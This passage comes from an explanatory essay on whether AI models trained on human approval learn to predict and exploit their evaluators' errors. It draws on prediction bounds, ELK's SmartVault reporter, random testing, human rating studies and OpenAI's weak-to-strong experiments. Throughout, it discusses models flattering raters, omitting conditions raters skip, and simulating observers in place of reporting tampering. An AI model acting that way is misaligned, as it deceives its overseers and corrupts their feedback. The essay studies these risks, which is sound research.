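ξ(x) ≥ wₖνₖ(x), and therefore −log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ νₖ(x) − log₂ wₖ.

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive verdicts, so −log₂ of that probability is the total loss. The mixture's total loss thus exceeds that of a predictor that knew the person's type from the start by at most −log₂ wₖ. With 1,024 equally likely types, this limit is 10 bits, however many verdicts there are. Over 1,000 verdicts, it averages 0.01 bits per verdict.

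In the earlier example, two equally common kinds of rater choose A 90% and 30% of the time. For a new rater, the mixture first predicts A with 60% probability. If she chooses A, the odds that she is the first kind rise to three to one, and the next prediction is 75%. After a second A it is 84%, and after a third about 88%. If she is the first kind, the mixture's log loss over these three verdicts is 0.95 bits higher than that of a predictor given her kind, and the total difference can never exceed 1 bit.

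Even with a limit of 10 bits, the model might need thousands of verdicts to identify her type, because two types may agree on nearly everything. Confusing those two in the meantime hardly affects the model's predictions.

The guarantee is weaker for wrong guesses than for log loss. Hutter shows that the square root of the mixture's expected number of errors is at most √(2 ln(1/w)) larger than that of a predictor that knows the person's type, or about 3.7 larger for 1,024 types. If noise alone causes 200 errors in 1,000 verdicts, the mixture's expected errors could reach 319, so not knowing the type lowers accuracy by up to 12 percentage points. Over 100,000 verdicts with the same noise rate, expected errors could rise from 20,000 to about 21,070, which lowers accuracy by only about one point.

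These guarantees hold only if the person is one of the types. If she isn't, the mixture still does nearly as well as the type that fits her best, but that type may lose a little on every verdict. A loss of 0.05 bits per verdict adds up to 50 bits after 1,000 verdicts.

She also must change only in ways that some type describes. A type can include change, such as "strict at first, lenient after a few hundred summaries". If a rater can switch once, from any of 1,024 types to any other and at any point in 1,000 verdicts, there are about a billion combinations, and the limit rises to about 30 bits.

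Finally, the model has to observe the evaluator's verdicts. A chatbot talking to a stranger sees few or none. A model in training gets verdicts only on answers it has tried, so it may never learn how she would have judged the others.

Real people probably don't fall neatly into 1,024 types. If they differ along continuous traits, such as strictness, the limit grows slowly, by about 1.7 bits per trait each time the number of verdicts increases tenfold. With 20 traits, going from 100 verdicts to 1,000 adds about 33 bits.

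Ray Solomonoff, whose work on universal prediction dates from the 1960s, found a way to avoid choosing the types. His mixture includes every computable source of verdicts, including those that involve chance, and gives each a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The expected extra loss is then at most K bits, a result that *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) traces to a paper he published in 1978. No computer can calculate this mixture exactly, so real predictors can only approximate it.

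The universal version is useful only if K is small compared with the number of verdicts. A predictor that gives every verdict a probability of 50% loses 1,000 bits over 1,000 verdicts. If describing the rater from scratch takes a billion bits, a guarantee of losing at most a billion extra bits is worthless.

Knowledge of people in general shortens the description a model needs of a particular evaluator. Hutter notes that a predictor can start with the universal weights, update them on all its past experience, and then apply the result to a new problem. A language model that has read a great deal by and about people is in roughly this position. If it had an accurate description of every living person, it would need at most 33 bits to identify which of about 8 billion people it was facing. No model has such descriptions, and how far a typical evaluator differs from a model's picture of people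 in general would have to be measured.

A model that seeks approval can also avoid much of this difficulty. If all 1,024 types approve flattering answers more often than honest ones, it can flatter the evaluator without identifying the evaluator's type.

### Hidden information

Greater capability does not give a model facts it lacks. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on language models that judge other models' answers. In one case, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

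Kumar and two colleagues at the company Hosho compared three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, on a benchmark of claims that people had checked against their sources. Without the source, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With the source, it was between 0.775 and 0.795. Most of the numerical predictions that the researchers had derived from theory failed, but the worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it.

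The same limit applies to a model that predicts an evaluator. Suppose two cases look identical to the model, but the evaluator approves one and rejects the other because of a document that only she has read. The model must predict the same verdict for both unless it can infer what the document says. The engineer's summary of the water-filter report is secret, but if it is accurate, a model that understands the filter can work out much of what it says. In that case the best way to predict the rater's verdict is to find the right answer, which is what her employer wants the model to do.

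Developers sometimes hide information from a model for this reason. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) gave AI graders "privileged information" that the models producing the answers did not see, such as a worked solution or a guideline for the particular kind of question. On RewardBench, which tests agreement with human preferences, this information raised the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 82.1% to 88.0%, nearly the same as the 88.1% that the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored without it. Pro scored 94.4% with it. However, Zhou and colleagues had distilled some of the guidelines from rated examples in the same benchmark, which may have inflated the gains.

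They also tested the graders on 269 questions about images, where privileged information more than doubled the graders' correlation with the average rating of five people. Reference answers written by experts helped the most. Human graders also improved, but by less.

References seem to help weaker judges most. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports this for 11 open models, and also reports that references raised the average agreement between two judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Judges who share a reference are probably easier to predict for a model that can work out its contents.

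However, a hidden reference does not always determine the verdict. *Judging Against the Reference*, a 2026 study, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones. Model judges often disregarded the reference when it conflicted with their prior beliefs, and common changes to the prompt did not fix this. A model can predict such a judge's verdict from the judge's beliefs, without access to the reference.

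References can also make judgments worse when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found that showing the original article to a judge of news summaries improved its precision, but adding a correct reference summary undid 82% of that improvement. All these results come from AI judges, and people may use a reference differently.

### The operator who knows the plan

Christiano and colleagues considered using hidden information to train an honest reporter for the SmartVault. Labelers normally know only what they can see in the videos. Suppose instead that a trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video. The operator might exploit one of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, and an observer might not check for that one. A reporter that simulates this observer will contradict the operator's label and be penalized,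 while a direct translator will answer correctly if the AI has recognized the trick.

But the operator's plan uses only ideas that people can understand, so the observer could follow it if the operator explained it. A reporter that does the best inference it can with human concepts could therefore match the operator's labels. In training, it would make mistakes only where the AI had also missed the trick, and the translator would make mistakes there too.

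| Case | Operator's label | Simulated observer | Best-effort inference | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the AI recognizes the operator's trick | Tampering | No tampering | Tampering | Tampering |
| Training: the AI misses the operator's trick | Tampering | No tampering | No tampering | No tampering |
| Later: a trick based on physics no person knows | None | No tampering | No tampering | Tampering |

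The operator's labels rule out the simulated observer, but they do not distinguish best-effort inference from translation. Those two differ only in the last case, which no person can label, because an operator who carried out such a trick would have done so by accident and would know no more about it than the observer.

Encryption limits best-effort inference. The operator could write a text, encrypt it, and answer questions about what it says. An observer with the same mind as the operator would need an exponentially long time to recover the text, and a much more capable model might also fail, even if they had all the information needed to find the answer.

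Christiano and colleagues saw some hope in the translator's possible advantage in computing time. If training included enough questions that took a lot of computation to answer from the video but that the AI had already answered for its own purposes, translation might become the method that needed less computation. A question about the encrypted text would not help, because the AI can't read the text either, so both reporters could fail on it. Christiano and colleagues did not find a set of questions that would reliably favor the translator, and left the idea for further research.

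### Random and secret tests

An evaluator can also hide which questions will count. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator, who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer, who may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for that list, which can fall short of what would be best for society. If the evaluator instead picks one task at random from a secret list, the developer's best response is to do well on average across all the tasks that might come up. A developer who overestimates what the evaluator knows will then train for tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

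How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most

4B × TV,

where B is the largest difference in score that two models can have on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the tasks' real importance. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

Each round of testing gives away part of the secret. If the evaluator reveals k tasks per round, and there are F tasks in all, a developer who began with accurate beliefs about what matters will gradually learn what the evaluator tests instead. After t rounds, the shortfall is at most

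4B × kt / (kt + F).

With 400 tasks and four revealed per round, the fraction is 9% after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores noisier.

Truong and colleagues also simulated the game with 400 tasks derived from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The shortfall grew over 200 rounds when the evaluator kept drawing from the same narrow selection, but rose and then fell when the evaluator kept finding and filling gaps in the selection.

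The game concerns companies and benchmarks, but a person who rates single answers can also randomize. Suppose the rater reads the appendix for one summary in five, chosen at random, and the model can't tell which. If leaving out the low-flow condition raises approval by 10 points when she doesn't check, the omission still raises approval on average unless it lowers approval by more than 40 points when she does. Because the model can't tell when she is checking, it can't include the condition only in those cases, but the penalty has to be large enough to give it a reason to include the condition at all.

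### Doing the opposite of the prediction

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that a person could defeat a predictor even without hiding anything. He imagined someone who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, knows all the predictor's data, and has time to calculate what follows from them. She works out the prediction and does something else, so the data imply either a false prediction or none. She could also decide by tossing a coin, but with two options the predictor would still be right half the time.

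Scriven extends the argument to averages, which matter for the reply to the objection from noise. If the predictor concludes that the person being predicted will choose an option r% of the time, she can choose it (100 − r)% of the time instead, or at some other rate if r is 50. An evaluator who learned that a model expected her to approve 70% of flattering answers could approve only 30%.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that both the predictor and the person can finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the person will do, and she has to calculate what the predictor will conclude, so each calculation must include the other. How much calculating each of them must do therefore depends on how much the other does. If only the predictor finishes, the person never learns the prediction and it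 comes true. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given predictor there could be a person who out-calculates it, but it does not follow that some person could defeat every possible predictor. They also consider a person who can calculate for as long as necessary. If the predictor can do the same and the two cannot both finish, neither will ever stop, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

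When the evaluator is much weaker than the model, normally only the model can finish simulating the other. But the evaluator can sometimes work out what the model predicts without reproducing its whole calculation. If the prediction comes from a simple rule, such as "she picks the smoother summary", she can apply the rule herself.

The model's answers may also reveal its predictions. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The refusal reveals that the insurer expects another accident, and the driver may prove the insurer wrong by taking more care. Similarly, when a model has trained on an evaluator's approval, its answers are evidence of what it has learned she approves of.

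Rejecting them all would make her verdicts useless for telling better answers from worse ones. Scriven's argument requires someone who cares more about surprising the predictor than about anything else at stake in the choice, and such a person would be a poor evaluator. But she can respond as the driver does. If she notices that the model's summaries keep leaving out conditions, she can start reading the appendices. The old prediction then fails because she has stopped making the mistake, though the model can learn her new habits with further training.

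### Evaluators with AI assistance

An evaluator helped by a capable AI may no longer be weaker than the model being trained. Christiano remarked in 2021 that a model cannot easily represent or simulate another model as large as itself. If the evaluator's verdict depends on a long calculation by that AI, the model being trained may not have enough computing time to reproduce it.

Christiano used this idea to extend his scheme with two heads, which on its own could at best remove the simulator's advantage in simplicity. He added a second, more careful source of labels, in which people use many recordings and AI assistants to work out what happened. Training would include cases in which these labels correct a mistake by a person working alone, so a program that predicts the lone person would no longer fit the data. A program that predicts the careful process would fit, but it would have to account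 for the AI assistants. He supposed that it would therefore need 2,000 bits, compared with 1,000 for predicting the lone person, which would make it more complex than the honest program.

He called the assumptions behind this "somewhat-heroic". His biggest concern about the extra 1,000 bits was that predicting the lone person efficiently might need equally complicated methods, in which case the assistants would add little.

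An assisted evaluator can also make errors that are easy to predict without simulating anyone. Zhou and colleagues found that a simple preference for its own answers would have produced 43.3% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's grading mistakes on the image questions when it had no privileged information, and 45.5% when it did. A preference for longer answers would have produced 73.3% of the mistakes without the information and 63.6% with it. If an evaluator relies on an assistant with such preferences, a model can exploit them as it would exploit a person's. If the assistant is a copy of the model, the model may be able to predict the assistant's advice by considering what it would say itself.

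Christiano and colleagues also doubted that people could keep up with the AI even if their assistants were honest and taught them as much as possible. People with such help could label more of the AI's tricks correctly, and those labels would rule out a reporter that used only their original concepts. But the AI acquires its knowledge through gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of a network to reduce its errors, and this may take much less computation than producing knowledge that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compared a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, with a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does, which could take far more computation to train. Given the same amount of computation, the AI might therefore stay ahead of its assisted evaluators, and a reporter that used their improved concepts would still miss whatever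 those concepts did not cover.

They also imagined letting people adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos, even one they could not have discovered by ordinary science. That could close the gap in knowledge, but the best model might have no part that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it could predict every frame of the video and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

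## How consistent and predictable human judges are

Psychologists predicted experts' decisions with simple formulas decades before language models existed. In judgment analysis, a researcher records an expert's decisions on many cases, finds the weights on the facts of each case that best reproduce those decisions, and uses that formula to predict the next ones. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, did this for 29 clinical psychologists who had read 861 psychiatric patients' scores on the MMPI, a personality test. The clinicians rated each patient's set of 11 scores on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, and Goldberg compared their ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses of psychosis or neurosis.

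Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. A typical formula's output correlated with its clinician's ratings at about 0.77. It correlated with the diagnoses at 0.31, slightly better than the 0.28 for the clinician's own ratings, and 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than their clinician. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only about 86 patients at a time and tested them on the other 775, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

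### Why a formula can beat the judge it copies

Goldberg explained this result with an equation from 1964, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

Rₑ measures how well the best possible weights would predict the diagnoses. G measures how closely predictions from the clinician's weights match predictions from the best ones. Rₛ measures how closely the clinician's ratings match the predictions from the clinician's own weights. C is above zero if the clinician uses something valid that the weights cannot capture, such as a combination of two scores that helps predict the diagnosis.

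For the typical clinician, the first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or about 0.24, and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05. The formula always applies the same weights, so its accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Removing the clinician's inconsistency, which Goldberg attributed to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, raises accuracy by 0.07, while losing the clinician's real insight lowers it by 0.05.

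The formula drops the noise but keeps the clinician's policy, including its flaws. The best weights would have reached 0.46, so the typical clinician's poor weights accounted for a loss of 0.15, about twice the loss from inconsistency. Similarly, a formula fitted to the rater of the water-filter summaries would give no weight to conditions in the appendix, so it would repeat her mistake even on days when she happened to read the appendix.

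*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 78 papers that used this method, covering 259 judgment tasks (249 in the 2008 journal version) and almost 320,000 judgments. Its averages show the same pattern as Goldberg's study.

| | Goldberg's typical clinician | Average in Karelaia and Hogarth |
|---|---|---|
| Match between the judge's weights and the best ones (G) | 0.68 | 0.81 |
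| Predictability of the right answer (Rₑ) | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Consistency with the judge's own formula (Rₛ) | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy of the judge | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy of the formula | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The 0.64 was estimated from the same judgments that supplied the weights, which tends to make a formula look more accurate than it is. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that, after adjusting for differences between tasks, experts followed their own policies more consistently than novices did, although their weights were no better. Expert evaluators may therefore be easier to predict than amateurs.

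None of these formulas reproduces a judge's reasoning. Goldberg recounts a 1961 experiment in which people tried to learn a complicated rule about the size, shape and color of objects. One person's answers correlated with the rule at 0.84. A weighted sum fitted to those answers did better and correlated with it at 0.89, even though the rule was not a weighted sum.

Goldberg reports that formulas generally predict a judge's ratings about as well as the judge's own earlier ratings do. If a judge's repeated ratings correlate at 0.77, a formula would therefore reach about 0.77. The noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation any predictor could be expected to reach, is the square root of 0.77, or about 0.88. A more capable model could close some of this gap by learning the combinations of facts that a weighted sum misses.

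Groups are easier to predict than individuals. When Goldberg averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient, a formula's predictions correlated with the average at 0.89, compared with 0.77 for one clinician's ratings. The formula was no more accurate than the average (0.33 against 0.35), because averaging had already removed most of the noise. A reward model trained on many raters' pooled verdicts has a similarly predictable target.

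### Agreement among people who rate AI outputs

People who rate chatbots read prose rather than the 11 numbers the clinicians read, and they often have only loose instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an early public dataset of chatbot ratings from 2022, raters and researchers agreed on 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare answers from that dataset, and they agreed with its labels only 56.1% of the time.

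Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two newer datasets in which several people judged every pair. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa was 0.268 in MultiPref, where raters clearly diverged on 39% of the pairs, and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, where they clearly diverged on 24%.

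More recent figures vary widely with the task. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images against a reference explanation, and any two of them gave the same score 57.6% of the time on average. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite sides 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, only one of them called a tie. Agreement was much higher in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), where nine people rated 300 AI responses and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another.

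An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing the task and the rating scale. For example, if raters can't call a tie, a person who finds both answers acceptable has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) treats this forced choice as a source of variation separate from rater error.

### The same rater, asked again

To measure how much of the disagreement between people is noise, researchers have to ask the same person twice, because two perfectly consistent people can have different tastes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people chose the same answer again 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Strength of preference also helps predict other people's choices. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*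 (2026), when several raters in the HelpSteer3 dataset favored the same response, another rater was more likely to agree if those raters' preference was strong.

A repeat rate of 73.9% implies a noise ceiling between about 74% and 85% for those strong preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also describes a predictor much like Goldberg's, a formula with 12 weighted features, such as the relevance of the personal details in an answer. It correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people whose choices were not used to fit it, while a language model that judged the answers directly predicted 59.6%. The formula may therefore be close to the ceiling, but the repeat rate comes from only 46 comparisons and could easily be off by 13 points. Human judges are also not always this inconsistent. When eight people rated the similarity of AI responses for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through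 a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), their second ratings never differed from the first by more than one point on a five-point scale.

Small changes in wording can have large effects on a person's ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. Not all of this variation is noise, because a model that learned how wording affects such a rater could predict part of it.

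Wu tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their choices. After participants picked one of two answers, Wu sometimes showed them the other answer on the next page, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One person had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate" after the swap.

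The swap shows that people's explanations can be poor evidence of how they decided. A developer who used such explanations to train a model to emulate raters would partly be teaching it reasons that people made up afterwards. The swap doesn't show that people would choose differently if asked again, since they never saw the two answers side by side a second time.

### Noise, taste and group differences

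To break disagreement fully into its components, a study would need many people to judge the same items several times each. Most studies have only part of this data, so they estimate the components in different ways. Zhang and colleagues read pairs of answers on which raters had diverged and looked for the likely cause. Answer length played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and an ambiguous prompt in about a fifth. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or minded less than others, played a part in 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes by the raters.

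That conclusion probably understates the noise in human judgments. The study had no repeated judgments, so it could not show whether a rater who preferred the short answer would do so again. It also left out pairs on which every rater's preference was slight, and raters tend to repeat their choices least often on such pairs.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured stable differences between raters more directly. The researchers trained a language model to predict people's ratings, and compared how well it did with no information about the rater, with demographic details, and with some of the rater's other ratings. On all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments, a person's other ratings clearly improved the predictions. Noise alone could not produce this improvement, so the raters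 must differ in lasting ways.

Demographic details helped much less. Three of the four datasets included them, and they helped substantially only for political opinions, where party affiliation is informative. Groups based on people's values worked better. Sorensen and colleagues had a model write a short description of each rater's values, then grouped raters by these descriptions. For toxicity and political opinions, two groups kept more than half of the useful information about raters, and eight groups did about as well as a separate description for each person. Hate speech and moral judgments were harder to capture with a few groups. The results for chat preferences, the task most similar to RLHF, were less certain because there were only about 8,000 ratings.

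Raters can also differ simply in how strict they are. The four people who scored images in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* gave average scores ranging from 0.82 to 1.26.

People's consistency can also be related to how high they tend to rate things. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the rest. This may be partly because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

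### Raters simulated by language models

Developers have used language models in place of human raters to test training methods cheaply. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project, simulated annotators this way and had to add variability to make their feedback resemble people's. A model that always gives the most likely verdict may be the most accurate predictor of each verdict a person gives, but its verdicts across a whole dataset would be far too consistent to resemble a person's.

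Newer models still vary less than people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two people gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with each other on 82%. Each model matched the human verdicts about 64% of the time, more often than the people matched each other. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its own judgments more closely than human annotators did when each assessed the same 50 research papers twice. It also warns that a model can be consistent because it has the same bias on every run.

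A model can also agree with a group of people better than they agree with each other. The AI judge in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* had a kappa between 0.53 and 0.58 with each of the four individuals, but 0.729 with their majority verdict. That was higher than the kappa between any two of the people. The sample favored the judge somewhat, because the researchers had chosen images to cover the full range of its scores, but the result resembles Goldberg's finding that an average judgment is easier to predict than one person's.

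Adding random errors to an AI judge that is more consistent than humans would lower its overall agreement rate to the human level, but it would not reproduce the pattern of human disagreement. Real raters disagree most on close calls, and some of their disagreements recur because one person likes short answers and another likes long ones. A simulator that matched only the overall rate would miss these patterns, which a model in training could learn to exploit.

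### Mistakes that repeat

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two biases among the common sources of error in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and people prefer fluent wrong answers. It does not measure either bias. Preferring a longer answer is an error only when the extra words add nothing, and Zhang and colleagues note that although ratings favor longer answers overall, individuals often disagree about how long an answer should be.

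If a reward model scores longer answers higher, that is weak evidence that the raters preferred them. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some of the labels. With no labels reversed, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16. With half reversed, the labels held no information about what people preferred, but the correlation rose to 0.39, so the training process itself had produced a bias toward longer answers.

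A study of people's trust in an AI system provides better evidence of systematic error. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first stated how confident they were in each option. Then, having been told that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", they saw its answer and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

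After the research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer without any research. Half the participants also received questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but these did not make them more accurate. Experts who reviewed the questions for the wrong answers thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

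The participants' confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they were not completely credulous. All of them had heard that the AI was usually right, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that belief from the effect of the questions' difficulty. Either way, a model could exploit such evaluators by learning only that they accept an answer unless they find something that plainly contradicts it.

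Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier study in which people using a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the chatbot, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. That strategy raises accuracy without catching any of the chatbot's errors on questions the person can't answer.

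People differ in how much they defer to AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that among annotators checking AI-suggested labels, those with a more favorable view of AI left more of its wrong labels uncorrected. The accuracy of the first few suggestions they saw had no lasting effect. This suggests that an evaluator's trust in AI can be a stable trait, which a model could learn from the evaluator's past verdicts.

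### Harder material

It is unclear whether people become harder to predict as the work they evaluate gets more difficult. They might guess more, which would add noise, or they might rely more on simple cues such as fluency or the AI's reputation, which would make them more predictable. Karelaia and Hogarth's averages give some support to the second possibility. When judges had to weigh more than three facts, their weights matched the best ones less well (0.71, against 0.88 for simpler tasks), but they followed their own policies just as consistently, so the additional error was systematic and a predictor could have learned it.

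However, most of those tasks supplied the relevant facts as numbers, whereas someone evaluating a long report or a computer program first has to find the facts that matter. The term C averaged 0.13 in tasks where judges had to find the facts themselves, compared with 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth take this to mean that judges who had to find the facts relied on information the formulas left out. Predicting such judges may require a model that can read the material and work out what they are likely to notice, and a capable language model is better placed to do that than a formula with 11 weights.

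Researchers can measure evaluators' mistakes only if they know the right answers. Goldberg had the patients' diagnoses, and Recchia and colleagues had specialists to write or check their questions. When no available expert can judge an AI's work, researchers can still measure how often evaluators agree with one another and with themselves, but evaluators who all miss the same errors will score well on both.

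## Experiments training strong models on a weaker model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested whether training teaches a model to copy its evaluator's mistakes. They put small language models in the evaluator's place, trained larger models on a small model's labels for tasks with known answers, and measured how often the larger models repeated the small model's mistakes.

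The researchers first fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task. The supervisor then labeled new examples, with some errors, and the researchers fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, OpenAI's most advanced at the time, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The models answered 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense, solved chess puzzles, and predicted which answers people had preferred in the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

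The main measure was the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is a model's accuracy and the ceiling is the larger model trained on correct answers. Suppose the supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, the ceiling model 900, and the student 800. The student has recovered 100/200, or 50%, of the gap. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would recover 0%.

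This set-up removes two of the obstacles to simulating a human evaluator, noise and hidden information. A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, and the student receives everything the supervisor received. A good enough simulator could therefore match the supervisor on every question.

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. On the language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On the ChatGPT task, which was the closest to RLHF, students usually recovered only about 10%.

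### Overfitting and inverse scaling

The students did copy some of the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the ChatGPT data often rose and then fell before it finished its first pass through the training data. It had not seen any example twice, so it must have been learning a general pattern in the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best moment, which requires knowing the correct answers, would have raised recovery by about 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on the language tasks.

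Agreement rates also suggest that the student shares some of the supervisor's mistakes. In the example above, a student that answered all 1,000 questions correctly would agree with the supervisor only on the 700 that the supervisor got right. If the two agree on 800, they must share at least 100 mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, for all three kinds of task and all sizes of model.

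Yet within the range tested, larger students were worse at simulating the supervisor's errors, agreeing with them less often than smaller students did. Researchers call this inverse scaling, because larger models do worse at the task they were trained on, which here was matching the labels. This happened even though the larger students had more capacity to fit the labels and the researchers had not stopped their training early. The trend also appeared when the researchers scored the students' probabilities instead of their verdicts.

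To reduce the copying further, Burns and colleagues added a "confidence loss", a term in the training objective that strengthens the student's own verdicts even when they contradict the labels. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that later repeated the experiment with open models, explains that the simplest version trains the student on a blend of the supervisor's label and the student's current verdict, with the verdict rounded to yes or no. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 60% and the student gives it 40%, which rounds to "no", or 0%. An equal blend of 60% and 0% sets the target at 30%, so training pushes the student further from the supervisor's answer.

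The confidence loss raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest supervisor was paired with the largest student, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It slightly hurt smaller students, presumably because their own verdicts are less worth strengthening.

### Which errors a student copies

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied how easy the supervisor's errors were to simulate. They trained simple classifiers on the numerical features that a medium-sized model computes for a set of science questions. The supervisors used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the features that supervisor didn't use. In this case the student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than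 the supervisor was right.

The researchers then replaced these errors with the same number of random ones. Nothing in the questions predicted which labels were wrong, and the student became substantially more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

The third version is the closest to a human evaluator. The researchers took a supervisor that used 300 features and reversed some of its labels at random. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor was before they added this noise. It had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, much as Goldberg's formulas dropped the clinicians' inconsistency and kept their poor weights.

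Fine-tuned language models were just as sensitive to the type of error. When the wrong labels were always on the longest questions, students learned the pattern much faster than they learned a small model's natural errors. In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's verdict into each question, so a student could match the labels by repeating it. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to roughly 5%, though this varied widely between tasks. The students were still capable of better answers, so their earlier success had depended on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy.

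### Networks that fail to copy other networks

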